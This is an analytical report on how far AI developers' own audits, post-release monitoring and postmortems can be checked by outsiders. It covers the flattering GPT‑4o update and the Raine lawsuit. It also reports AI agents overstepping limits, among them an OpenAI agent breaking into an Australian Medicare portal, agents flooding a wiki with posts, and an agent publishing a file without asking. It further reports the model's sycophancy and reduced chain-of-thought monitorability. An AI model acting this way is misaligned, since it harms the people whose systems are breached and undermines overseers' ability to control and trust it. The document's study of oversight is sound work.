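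Giving the investigation to someone who did not approve the launch may not be enough of a precaution if that person also favoured it. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had chosen a course of action liked it better, and this preference accounted for the whole effect of responsibility on reinvestment. Participants who had not made the choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. In an AI company, many employees outside the launch team may believe in the product as firmly as those on it.

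Handing a decision to someone new can also fail as a precaution when that person has close ties to the original decision-maker. In the four experiments in *Vicarious entrapment*, new decision-makers who felt some psychological connection to the person who had started a failing project tended to put more money into it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, likewise found only conditional support for separating the original decision from later responsibility. An internal audit unit may therefore need social distance from product teams as well as its own reporting line to the board.

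In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) examined how people looked for information after learning that their decision had gone badly. Contrary to a widely cited earlier study, the search was not biased. People may therefore defend their choices without avoiding bad news. A developer's investigators might collect a fair set of transcripts and still judge them too leniently, and an outside reviewer who only checked which records the team had opened would miss this.

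Another proposed remedy is to judge people on how well they reasoned rather than on how the decision turned out, so that they have less need to defend a bad result. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared this with several other techniques in *Deescalation Strategies* and found that it reduced commitment to losing projects. Many software companies apply a similar idea when they write postmortems that avoid blaming individuals.

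But Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, could not reproduce the original effects, although they followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. They then ran a second experiment that held people more strongly to account. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists the replication as failed in its entry *Deescalation strategies*. Blameless postmortems may still encourage engineers to report mistakes, but these experiments offer little support for the idea that such postmortems make managers more willing to abandon a failing project.

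Managers may also keep selling a product they know is dangerous. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, asked groups to play the board of a company selling a drug that had proved dangerous. None of the 57 groups given the standard instructions agreed to withdraw it, and 79 per cent took steps to prevent its removal. When Armstrong described that decision in a questionnaire, 97 per cent of respondents called it irresponsible.

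This was a role-play, without real patients or lawsuits, and participants may have exaggerated what they thought a director's job required. Still, it shows why an accurate self-audit may not be enough, because the people who receive it may decide to do nothing. OpenAI did withdraw the flattering version of GPT‑4o within days, but that decision was easier because it had an earlier version to return to and customers were already complaining.

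### Firms that report their own violations

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared US facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations under the EPA's audit policy with similar facilities that had not. After a facility disclosed, regulators shifted inspections away from it. Facilities that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance.

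The finding is partial evidence against Pfaff and Sanchirico's worry that firms would confess to minor offences to hide worse ones. If most firms had done so, their environmental performance should not have improved. Compliance records alone would be weaker evidence, because inspectors who visit a plant less often will find fewer violations there.

The study cannot prove that disclosing made a firm more careful. Firms chose whether to disclose, and those already trying to improve may have been more willing to do so. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* found that firms used the policy mostly for relatively minor violations, such as faulty record-keeping. An AI developer that discloses a small fault therefore gives some evidence that it polices itself, but little evidence that it would disclose a fault that could force it to withdraw a model.

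### Face-analysis products after a public audit

Outsiders can also audit a product without the company's help and name the company when they publish the results. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was an early audit of this kind on AI products. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women.

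Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

| Product | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
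| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Not tested | 31.4% |

The products named in the first audit now made errors on 0.5 to 4.4 per cent of all the photographs. Kairos and Amazon, which it had not named, made errors on 6.6 and 8.7 per cent respectively. This suggests that public naming pushed companies to fix a fault they could have found earlier themselves.

The comparison has serious limits, though. It covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier results, so it is unclear whether their products were also improving. The named companies knew how the researchers had tested them, and could have improved more on similar photographs than on others.

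Amazon disputed the findings in early 2019. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, pointed out that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, not facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. He also objected that they had used an outdated version of Rekognition, and said Amazon's own tests of a newer version had not reproduced their results.

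Buolamwini replied that guessing a person's sex and identifying suspects rely on related techniques, so bias in one is a reason to examine the other. She added that customers may keep using older versions, and that outsiders could not check internal tests that Amazon had not published in full. Amazon was right that errors in guessing sex do not measure errors in identifying suspects. But it was selling the function that the researchers had tested, and outsiders could repeat the researchers' test, unlike the internal test Amazon cited in response.

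In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using Rekognition's facial recognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. It kept selling the product to other customers. Amazon imposed the ban during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and did not attribute it to the audit, so it's hard to tell how much the researchers contributed.

The researchers could do this work with about 1,300 photographs and no access to the companies' records because the products were on public sale and the fault was common. A rare chatbot fault would be much harder to find from outside, and outsiders cannot run such a test on a model that a company uses only internally.

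### Concealment and honest bias in AI laboratories

When an outsider finds a serious fault that a self-audit played down, the developer may have hidden it or sincerely misjudged it. The pattern of errors can help a reviewer tell which. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they would attract the least attention. If a developer's severity ratings repeatedly fell just short of the level that required it to notify a regulator or stop a launch, a reviewer should suspect deliberate understatement. The pattern wouldn't prove it, because sincere people may also decide close cases in their employer's favour.

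Deliberate concealment requires someone who knows the truth, so remedies can work by raising the chance of exposure or by making honesty more attractive. These remedies include unannounced re-checks, penalties for false statements, credit for early disclosure and protection for staff who speak up. The Gujarat trial supports re-checking, but only as part of a package that also stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. Penalties need more care, because punishing a company for the faults it knows about can discourage it from looking for faults.

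Penalties for lying do little to reduce honest bias, because biased people do not think they are lying. It makes more sense to change who judges the evidence and what they know at the time. The investigators should have had no part in the launch and no strong opinion in its favour, and they should not think of the developer as their client. A company could also mix transcripts from the faulty model with others from an earlier version and remove the version labels, so that readers rate them without knowing which ratings help the company. This is a reasonable precaution, but none of these studies tested it.

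Moore and colleagues asked some auditors to work out the right accounting for themselves before seeing the company's version, and showed others the company's version first. The order made no significant difference to the auditors' approval rates or to the effect of who had hired them. Asking an outside reviewer to form an opinion before reading the developer's postmortem may therefore not be enough to prevent bias if the reviewer already identifies with the developer.

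Re-checking a random sample can expose both cases that investigators hid and cases they misread, because it measures errors without having to establish a motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's investigators mark 10,000 transcripts as harmless. An outside team re-reads 500 of them at random and judges that 10 show serious misbehaviour. That 2 per cent rate suggests about 200 missed cases in the whole set. The two teams would have to agree on what counts as serious, preferably before either starts reading. The outside team would also have to draw its sample from the complete records, before the developer's normal deletion schedule removes them.

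## What monitoring after release can show

A second team can re-read transcripts only once somebody suspects a fault. The first sign of a fault in a released model may be a complaint, a poor result in a comparison of two versions, an alert from a program that scans conversations, an odd entry in an old transcript, or damage on somebody else's computers. Outsiders can check few of these signs themselves.

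### Ratings and complaints

Users report faults they notice and dislike, but they are much less likely to report a wrong answer that sounds right or a fault they enjoy. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may reward a reply for agreeing with them even when it is incorrect, so ratings can rise while a model gets worse. A developer that watched only the average rating in April 2025 might have mistaken GPT‑4o's flattery for an improvement.

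Complaints don't show how often a fault occurs either, because nobody knows what share of affected users complain. A thousand complaints could mean a few thousand cases or a few million. Anyone can read public complaints, but only the developer can see users' ratings or match a complaint to its transcript.

### How much a clean sample rules out

A developer can also read a random sample of conversations without waiting for complaints. Suppose it reads n of them and finds no sign of a fault. If the fault's true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

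(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Conversations read, all clean | Upper bound on the rate | Cases this permits in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A company could truthfully report that it had read 100,000 conversations and found no sign of a fault, and the fault could still occur 30,000 times in the next billion. That may be tolerable for an irritating turn of phrase, but not for a reply that encourages suicide.

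The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every case. If the reader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. And it assumes that the conversations are independent, but 10,000 conversations from 100 heavy users may give a developer little more information than 100 conversations would. The sample excludes customers whose contracts forbid storage, so a clean result does not cover them. To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know how the developer drew the sample and to re-read part of it.

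### Classifiers and false alarms

Nobody can read 10 million conversations, so developers use classifiers, which are programs that label whether each conversation shows a certain behaviour. Classifiers find far more cases than reading a small sample would, but they are less reliable when the behaviour is rare.

Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the faulty conversations but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a billion conversations, it would catch 90,000 of the 100,000 faulty ones and flag about 10 million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 420 people a year. If the fault occurred only once in a million conversations, there would be 900 real cases among the same 10 million false alarms.

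The developer can make the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more real cases. In the first example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent for half of the flags to be real.

Reviewers can instead read a random sample of the flags. Among 1,000 flags they would expect about nine real cases, which is enough for only a very rough estimate of how common the fault is, since nine cases are compatible with a true average anywhere from about four to 17. They also can't use the sample to learn about faulty conversations that the classifier missed or to identify most of the people affected.

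Even when monitoring correctly flags a problem, staff must decide how to respond. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June 2025 OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. About a dozen of them debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, and the company banned the account. The user later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Canada, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. The danger in this case came from a user, but staff have similar discretion over faults in a model.

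### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the best-known figures from this kind of monitoring. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress in a conversation and to good and bad replies. It then estimated how often conversations in current traffic showed those signs, and how much an update to GPT‑5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced replies that fell short of the guides (called poor replies below).

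| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies in real use, against the August version of GPT‑5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Good replies on an automated test, previous and new GPT‑5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
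| Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT‑4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI had put its audience at 500 million people a week in April. At that size, 0.07 per cent is 350,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 750,000. The groups overlap, so the three shares can't be added together to get a total.

OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change these numbers considerably, and that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. The shares are so low that if the system wrongly flagged just 0.03 per cent of users and OpenAI did not correct for it, false positives would make up more than 40 per cent of the estimate for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would lower the estimate. The announcement gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell which effect is larger.

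The percentages of users also describe the users' condition, not the model's faults. OpenAI reported only relative reductions in faults during real use. A 65 per cent reduction could mean that poor replies fell from 30 in 100 to about 10, or from three in 100 to about one. Nobody outside the company can work out from these figures how many people in distress still received a poor reply.

Outsiders also cannot reproduce the estimates, because OpenAI holds both the conversations and the detection system. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but this is still a serious weakness because the figures concern the safety of hundreds of thousands of people. A reviewer could test the estimates on OpenAI's premises by labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, then publish only the error rates.

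More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and some of them rated over 1,800 replies from the new and old models. They agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which is better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, but they still disagreed on about one reply in four. Their ratings concern replies to difficult cases and are not evidence for the estimates of how many users are in distress.

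### Comparing two versions

The last two rows of the table come from comparison tests, in which both versions of a model answer the same questions. Such a test can reveal a change before anyone complains. Outsiders can run one too while both versions are available, but once the developer withdraws the old version, only the developer can repeat the test. A comparison also misses whatever its questions don't cover, as OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT‑4o's flattery even though the company's testers were uneasy.

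The choice of questions can exaggerate an improvement. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, poor replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in real use. In an addendum to the GPT‑5 system card, OpenAI says it built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, to leave room for measurable progress. That is sensible, but a new version that was just as weak in different places would also score better on these tests. A fair comparison would include cases the old version had handled well.

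The clinicians compared the new model with GPT‑4o, while the other figures compare it with an earlier GPT‑5, so the clinicians' 39 to 52 per cent can't be used to check the headline reduction of 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also cautioned that future measurements may not be comparable with these, since its guides and tools keep changing. A developer that changes its measure and its model at the same time should run the old measure on the new model at least once, so that readers can tell how much of the difference comes from each change.

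### Searching old transcripts with the developer's own models

Once a developer knows what kind of fault to look for, it can search its stored transcripts, but there are now far too many for people to read. By October 2026, OpenAI was using its own models to review around 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents. That took about 7,000 processors and more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts after intrusions by its Claude models.

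A search like this can uncover events that nobody noticed at the time, but the reviewing model may make mistakes. A model from the same company may have been trained on much of the same data, and might treat behaviour it should flag as normal. It might also favour text that resembles its own. A developer should measure both risks before relying on the results.

A developer can estimate how many faults its monitoring misses by planting known cases in the data. Suppose it plants 200 transcripts of confirmed misbehaviour and the reviewing model finds 150. The model has missed a quarter of them, so if it also finds 300 new cases, the true number of new cases is probably nearer 400. This correction works only for faults that resemble the planted ones. Outside readers who re-checked a random sample, as the colleges did in Gujarat, could find faults that both the developer and its model miss.

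A developer could also use another company's model to test its own. In 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with an agent based on Claude, which produced thousands of simulated conversations. Anthropic staff judged the results from Claude's summaries and their own reading. They were somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in every OpenAI model they tested except o3. A rival's model is less likely to share the developer's blind spots, but the rival has a commercial interest in the result. Because the conversations were simulated, the exercise could not show how often OpenAI's customers encountered the faults.

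Transcripts may become less informative as well. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested Astra, the model it began to release that September, it found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about possible misbehaviour. Reviewers still have a record of what the model did, but they will find it harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate breach of the rules.

Few people outside a company can check how well it searched. In a September 2026 letter, US Rep. Casar told Altman that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had requested on that summer's security incidents (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Logs can contain private data and details useful to attackers, but that is a better reason to withhold them from the public than from a reviewer bound to confidentiality.

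### Researchers, journalists and victims

Outsiders can monitor a released model best when it leaves public traces. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged the day after their report that it had not disclosed the episode.

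According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, Reuters found that OpenAI officials had learned of the posts weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The researchers and reporters added little to what OpenAI knew, but without them the public might have waited much longer to hear about the posts. Their main evidence was on a public website, so others could check it, which is rarely possible with a company's search of its own transcripts.

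Victims can detect a fault that leaves no public trace, as Hugging Face did, but only if they monitor their own systems well. Many small organisations do not, and someone misled by a chatbot may never realise it.

### A system for reporting flaws

Outsiders who find a fault may not know what to do with it. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, described three common reactions in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025). People say nothing because they don't know where to report the flaw, they email one company, or they post it on social media before anyone else can. Longpre also argued that company testers are skilled but too few to cover every use and language of systems with about a billion users.

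He and colleagues from more than a dozen institutions proposed a remedy, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard form with the details a developer needs to reproduce it and judge its urgency. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. In return, the researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly. Because a flaw in one model often appears in others, a shared Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected developer and track their responses.

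The legal promise matters because many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and researchers may need automated queries to find a rare fault. Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of these terms can deter researchers. HackerOne has an interest in the outcome, because it helped write the proposal and makes money running reward schemes for people who find flaws. Companies can fairly object that an attacker's automated probing can look the same as a researcher's. Registering researchers and limiting what they may do with their results could help, although strict registration would exclude ordinary users who find a fault by accident.

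By April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to pay for some reports of AI flaws, and HackerOne supported Anthropic's scheme. OpenAI assigns ordinary security flaws in its products numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. But its policy excludes model behaviour, such as hallucinations, and directs those reports to separate channels. A chatbot's tendency to flatter people would therefore not be listed in the catalogue. OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software sets no strict timelines for publication.

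In September 2026 OpenAI went further with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases in which its models act against the company's intentions. The framework allows OpenAI to publish a case before it has found the cause or a remedy. Disputes about disclosure go to an internal safety group and then to the company's leadership, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette*. The framework covers what OpenAI tells the public about its own findings, whereas Longpre and his colleagues wanted to help outsiders report theirs.

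OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, an agent worked out an answer with code, then put a file on the public internet without asking the user so that it could cite an online source. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI relata casos de comportamento 'preocupante' de modelos de IA* (2026) that all six cases came from training or tests. They therefore don't show how often customers encounter such behavior. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the AP that the process was still internal and voluntary, but a step in the right direction.

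### Delay in the Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had not released the model, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. The agent was researching medical spending, and it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

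Nobody noticed the break-in when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI searched billions of its agents' test and training runs, and its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made it public on 24 September, Australian time.

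The first 54 days of the delay reflect a failure to monitor the agent while it worked, and the next 29 were largely OpenAI's choice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and that it should have done so sooner, even with partial information.

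Kwon was right to concede this. A false alarm would have taken up some staff time at Services Australia, but saying nothing left the weakness open to anyone else who found it. The delay also made the agency more likely to lose its own records of the break-in before it knew to look for them. The agency was slow too, spending two weeks on checks and internal messages, but it could not start until OpenAI wrote.

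The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's dealings with other government websites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". Documents released later describe the agent's failed attempt to access the Institute's non-public data, so his early assurance was too generous.

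The victim would probably not have found the break-in alone. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was still searching test runs back to November 2025.

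At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Outsiders can't tell how reassuring this is without knowing how large the search was and how likely it was to detect such access.

The June break-in would have been harder to trace if a released model had carried it out. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day deletion rule, like Anthropic's default when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the transcript would have been deleted by about 19 July, before OpenAI documented the break-in in August.

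## Developers' own accounts of faults in released chatbots

A developer's own postmortem is usually the most detailed public account of a fault, and outsiders can seldom check it. Readers can, however, compare OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT‑4o update with other evidence, because journalists later interviewed many of the company's staff and bereaved families sued it over the same model.

### Training, testing and approving the update

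OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI said its engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in one model. They taught the model to imitate good replies, then adjusted it by reinforcement learning, scoring its replies on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behaviour.

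Whether training favours a frank or a flattering reply depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. Above about 29 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher. Either of two changes that each added five percentage points to approval's share would leave the frank reply ahead, but both together would put the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this kind between its new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and the other changes in the update.

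The combined model then had to pass several checks. OpenAI ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned malicious users but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use.

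Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and narrowed them to a handful, and that a version staff called HH won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

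The newspaper and the company differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, the field's word for this sort of flattery. Both accounts could be true if the team raised the problem in the channel but left it out of its formal findings. But the complaint the employees described was more specific than the vague unease suggested by the postmortem.

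OpenAI described the launch decision as a choice between good numbers and the subjective impressions of a few experts. The investigation adds a commercial motive. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company, and HH did well on it. OpenAI's postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't explain how much they counted in this decision.

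More return visits can mean that a product is useful, but they can also be a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in 2024 and followed another 981 for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may use chatbots more. The finding was still a reason not to count extra use as a clear improvement.

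### What the two postmortems left out

OpenAI's first account, on 29 April, was short, and Willison called it "relatively thin". It did not mention that testers had doubted the model before launch. OpenAI admitted this three days later in a longer account, which also described the training signals.

Employees had meanwhile offered their own explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US federal agencies, collects some of them. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, head of model behaviour, thought the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. If OpenAI's second account is right, the system message cannot have been the whole cause, because changing it on the Sunday night removed much of the harm but not all of it. According to Hill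 and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that met on the Monday to find the cause settled on a single one: training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's second account blamed several changes, and no published experiment shows which explanation is right.

The rollback was also less complete than readers would have assumed. OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". Staff called that version GG, and it dated from late March. Altman had acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and according to the investigation these included GG. The company did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. This was defensible, since many people used ChatGPT for those tasks, but neither postmortem told users that the replacement had a milder form of the same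 fault.

The postmortems covered only the update of 25 April, but the first warnings came earlier. In March, Altman and other executives had received many strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or mental distress. If the company had looked for other instances of the fault, in earlier versions and in more harmful forms, it would probably have rated its severity differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

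### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI's two accounts contain about a dozen promises between them. The main ones differ greatly in how far anyone outside can confirm them.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Test new versions for flattery before launch | OpenAI published scores for GPT‑5 in August 2025 |
| Block a launch over faults such as deception or flattery, even if user tests look good | Hard to see from outside, because a version that never launches usually leaves no public trace |
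| Give more weight to expert testers' impressions | Only OpenAI has the testers' reports |
| Add an opt-in trial before some launches | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", so its absence from a launch proves little |
| Announce even small updates and list their known limitations | Anyone can read the announcements, but not check whether the lists are complete |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Kept: by November 2025 users could pick styles such as "candid" and "friendly" |

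OpenAI's promise to test for flattery is the best supported. In its GPT‑5 system card, OpenAI reported that the new default model scored 0.052 on a flattery test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o (lower is better). OpenAI was later to this than Anthropic, which had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, even though OpenAI's own Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour.

In July 2025 the Georgetown brief criticized OpenAI for publishing no technical details of its repairs and for not arranging independent verification of them. It also raised the question of how the company had informed users who had received the faulty replies. Someone whom the model had praised for stopping their medication, as it did in one widely shared example, needed to know that the praise came from a fault, but was unlikely to see a blog post about training signals.

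Outsiders later tested the result, though not the process. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT‑5 with GPT‑4o. They found that the new model was better at recognising mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT‑5 still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests make OpenAI's claim of a safer model much more believable because they don't depend on the company's own figures.

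Long conversations remained the weak point. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in them. In February, about ten months after the rollback, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Within days of the rollback, Goldman (2025) had reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix.

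The pressure that had favoured HH also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, according to four employees. This pressure makes OpenAI's promise to block popular but flawed versions the most important one on the list, and outsiders have almost no means of checking it. The memo and Turley's statements do not prove that OpenAI broke any of its promises.

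### GPT‑4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT‑5 in August 2025. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT‑4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work, especially creative work, to another model, and that they preferred GPT‑4o's warmth. The company used their comments to shape GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because the improvements in those models were ready and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

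That percentage probably understates the demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that February, so 0.1 per cent could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some were deeply attached to the model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that users were trying to recreate it. OpenAI also kept GPT‑4o available through its API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models. The retirement therefore ended exposure for ChatGPT's own users, but not necessarily for people who used the model through other products.

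### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. He died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. The lawsuit concerned the design of GPT‑4o as a whole, which OpenAI had not questioned in its postmortems.

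According to the complaint, as summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April, yet the conversations continued. This is compatible with the newspaper's finding that OpenAI was not searching for distressed users, if software scored the messages and nobody acted on the scores. In that case, the company could detect the danger but had no procedure for containing it. The complaint also alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

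The *First Amended Complaint*, filed later by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, blames deliberate choices rather than a glitch. It alleges that OpenAI originally told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but replaced this in May 2024, five days before GPT‑4o's launch, with an instruction to help users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". It also alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

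The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause, because a teenager whose condition was worsening might have used the chatbot more under either rule. A better test would compare many users' conversations before and after each change, but only OpenAI has the data for that.

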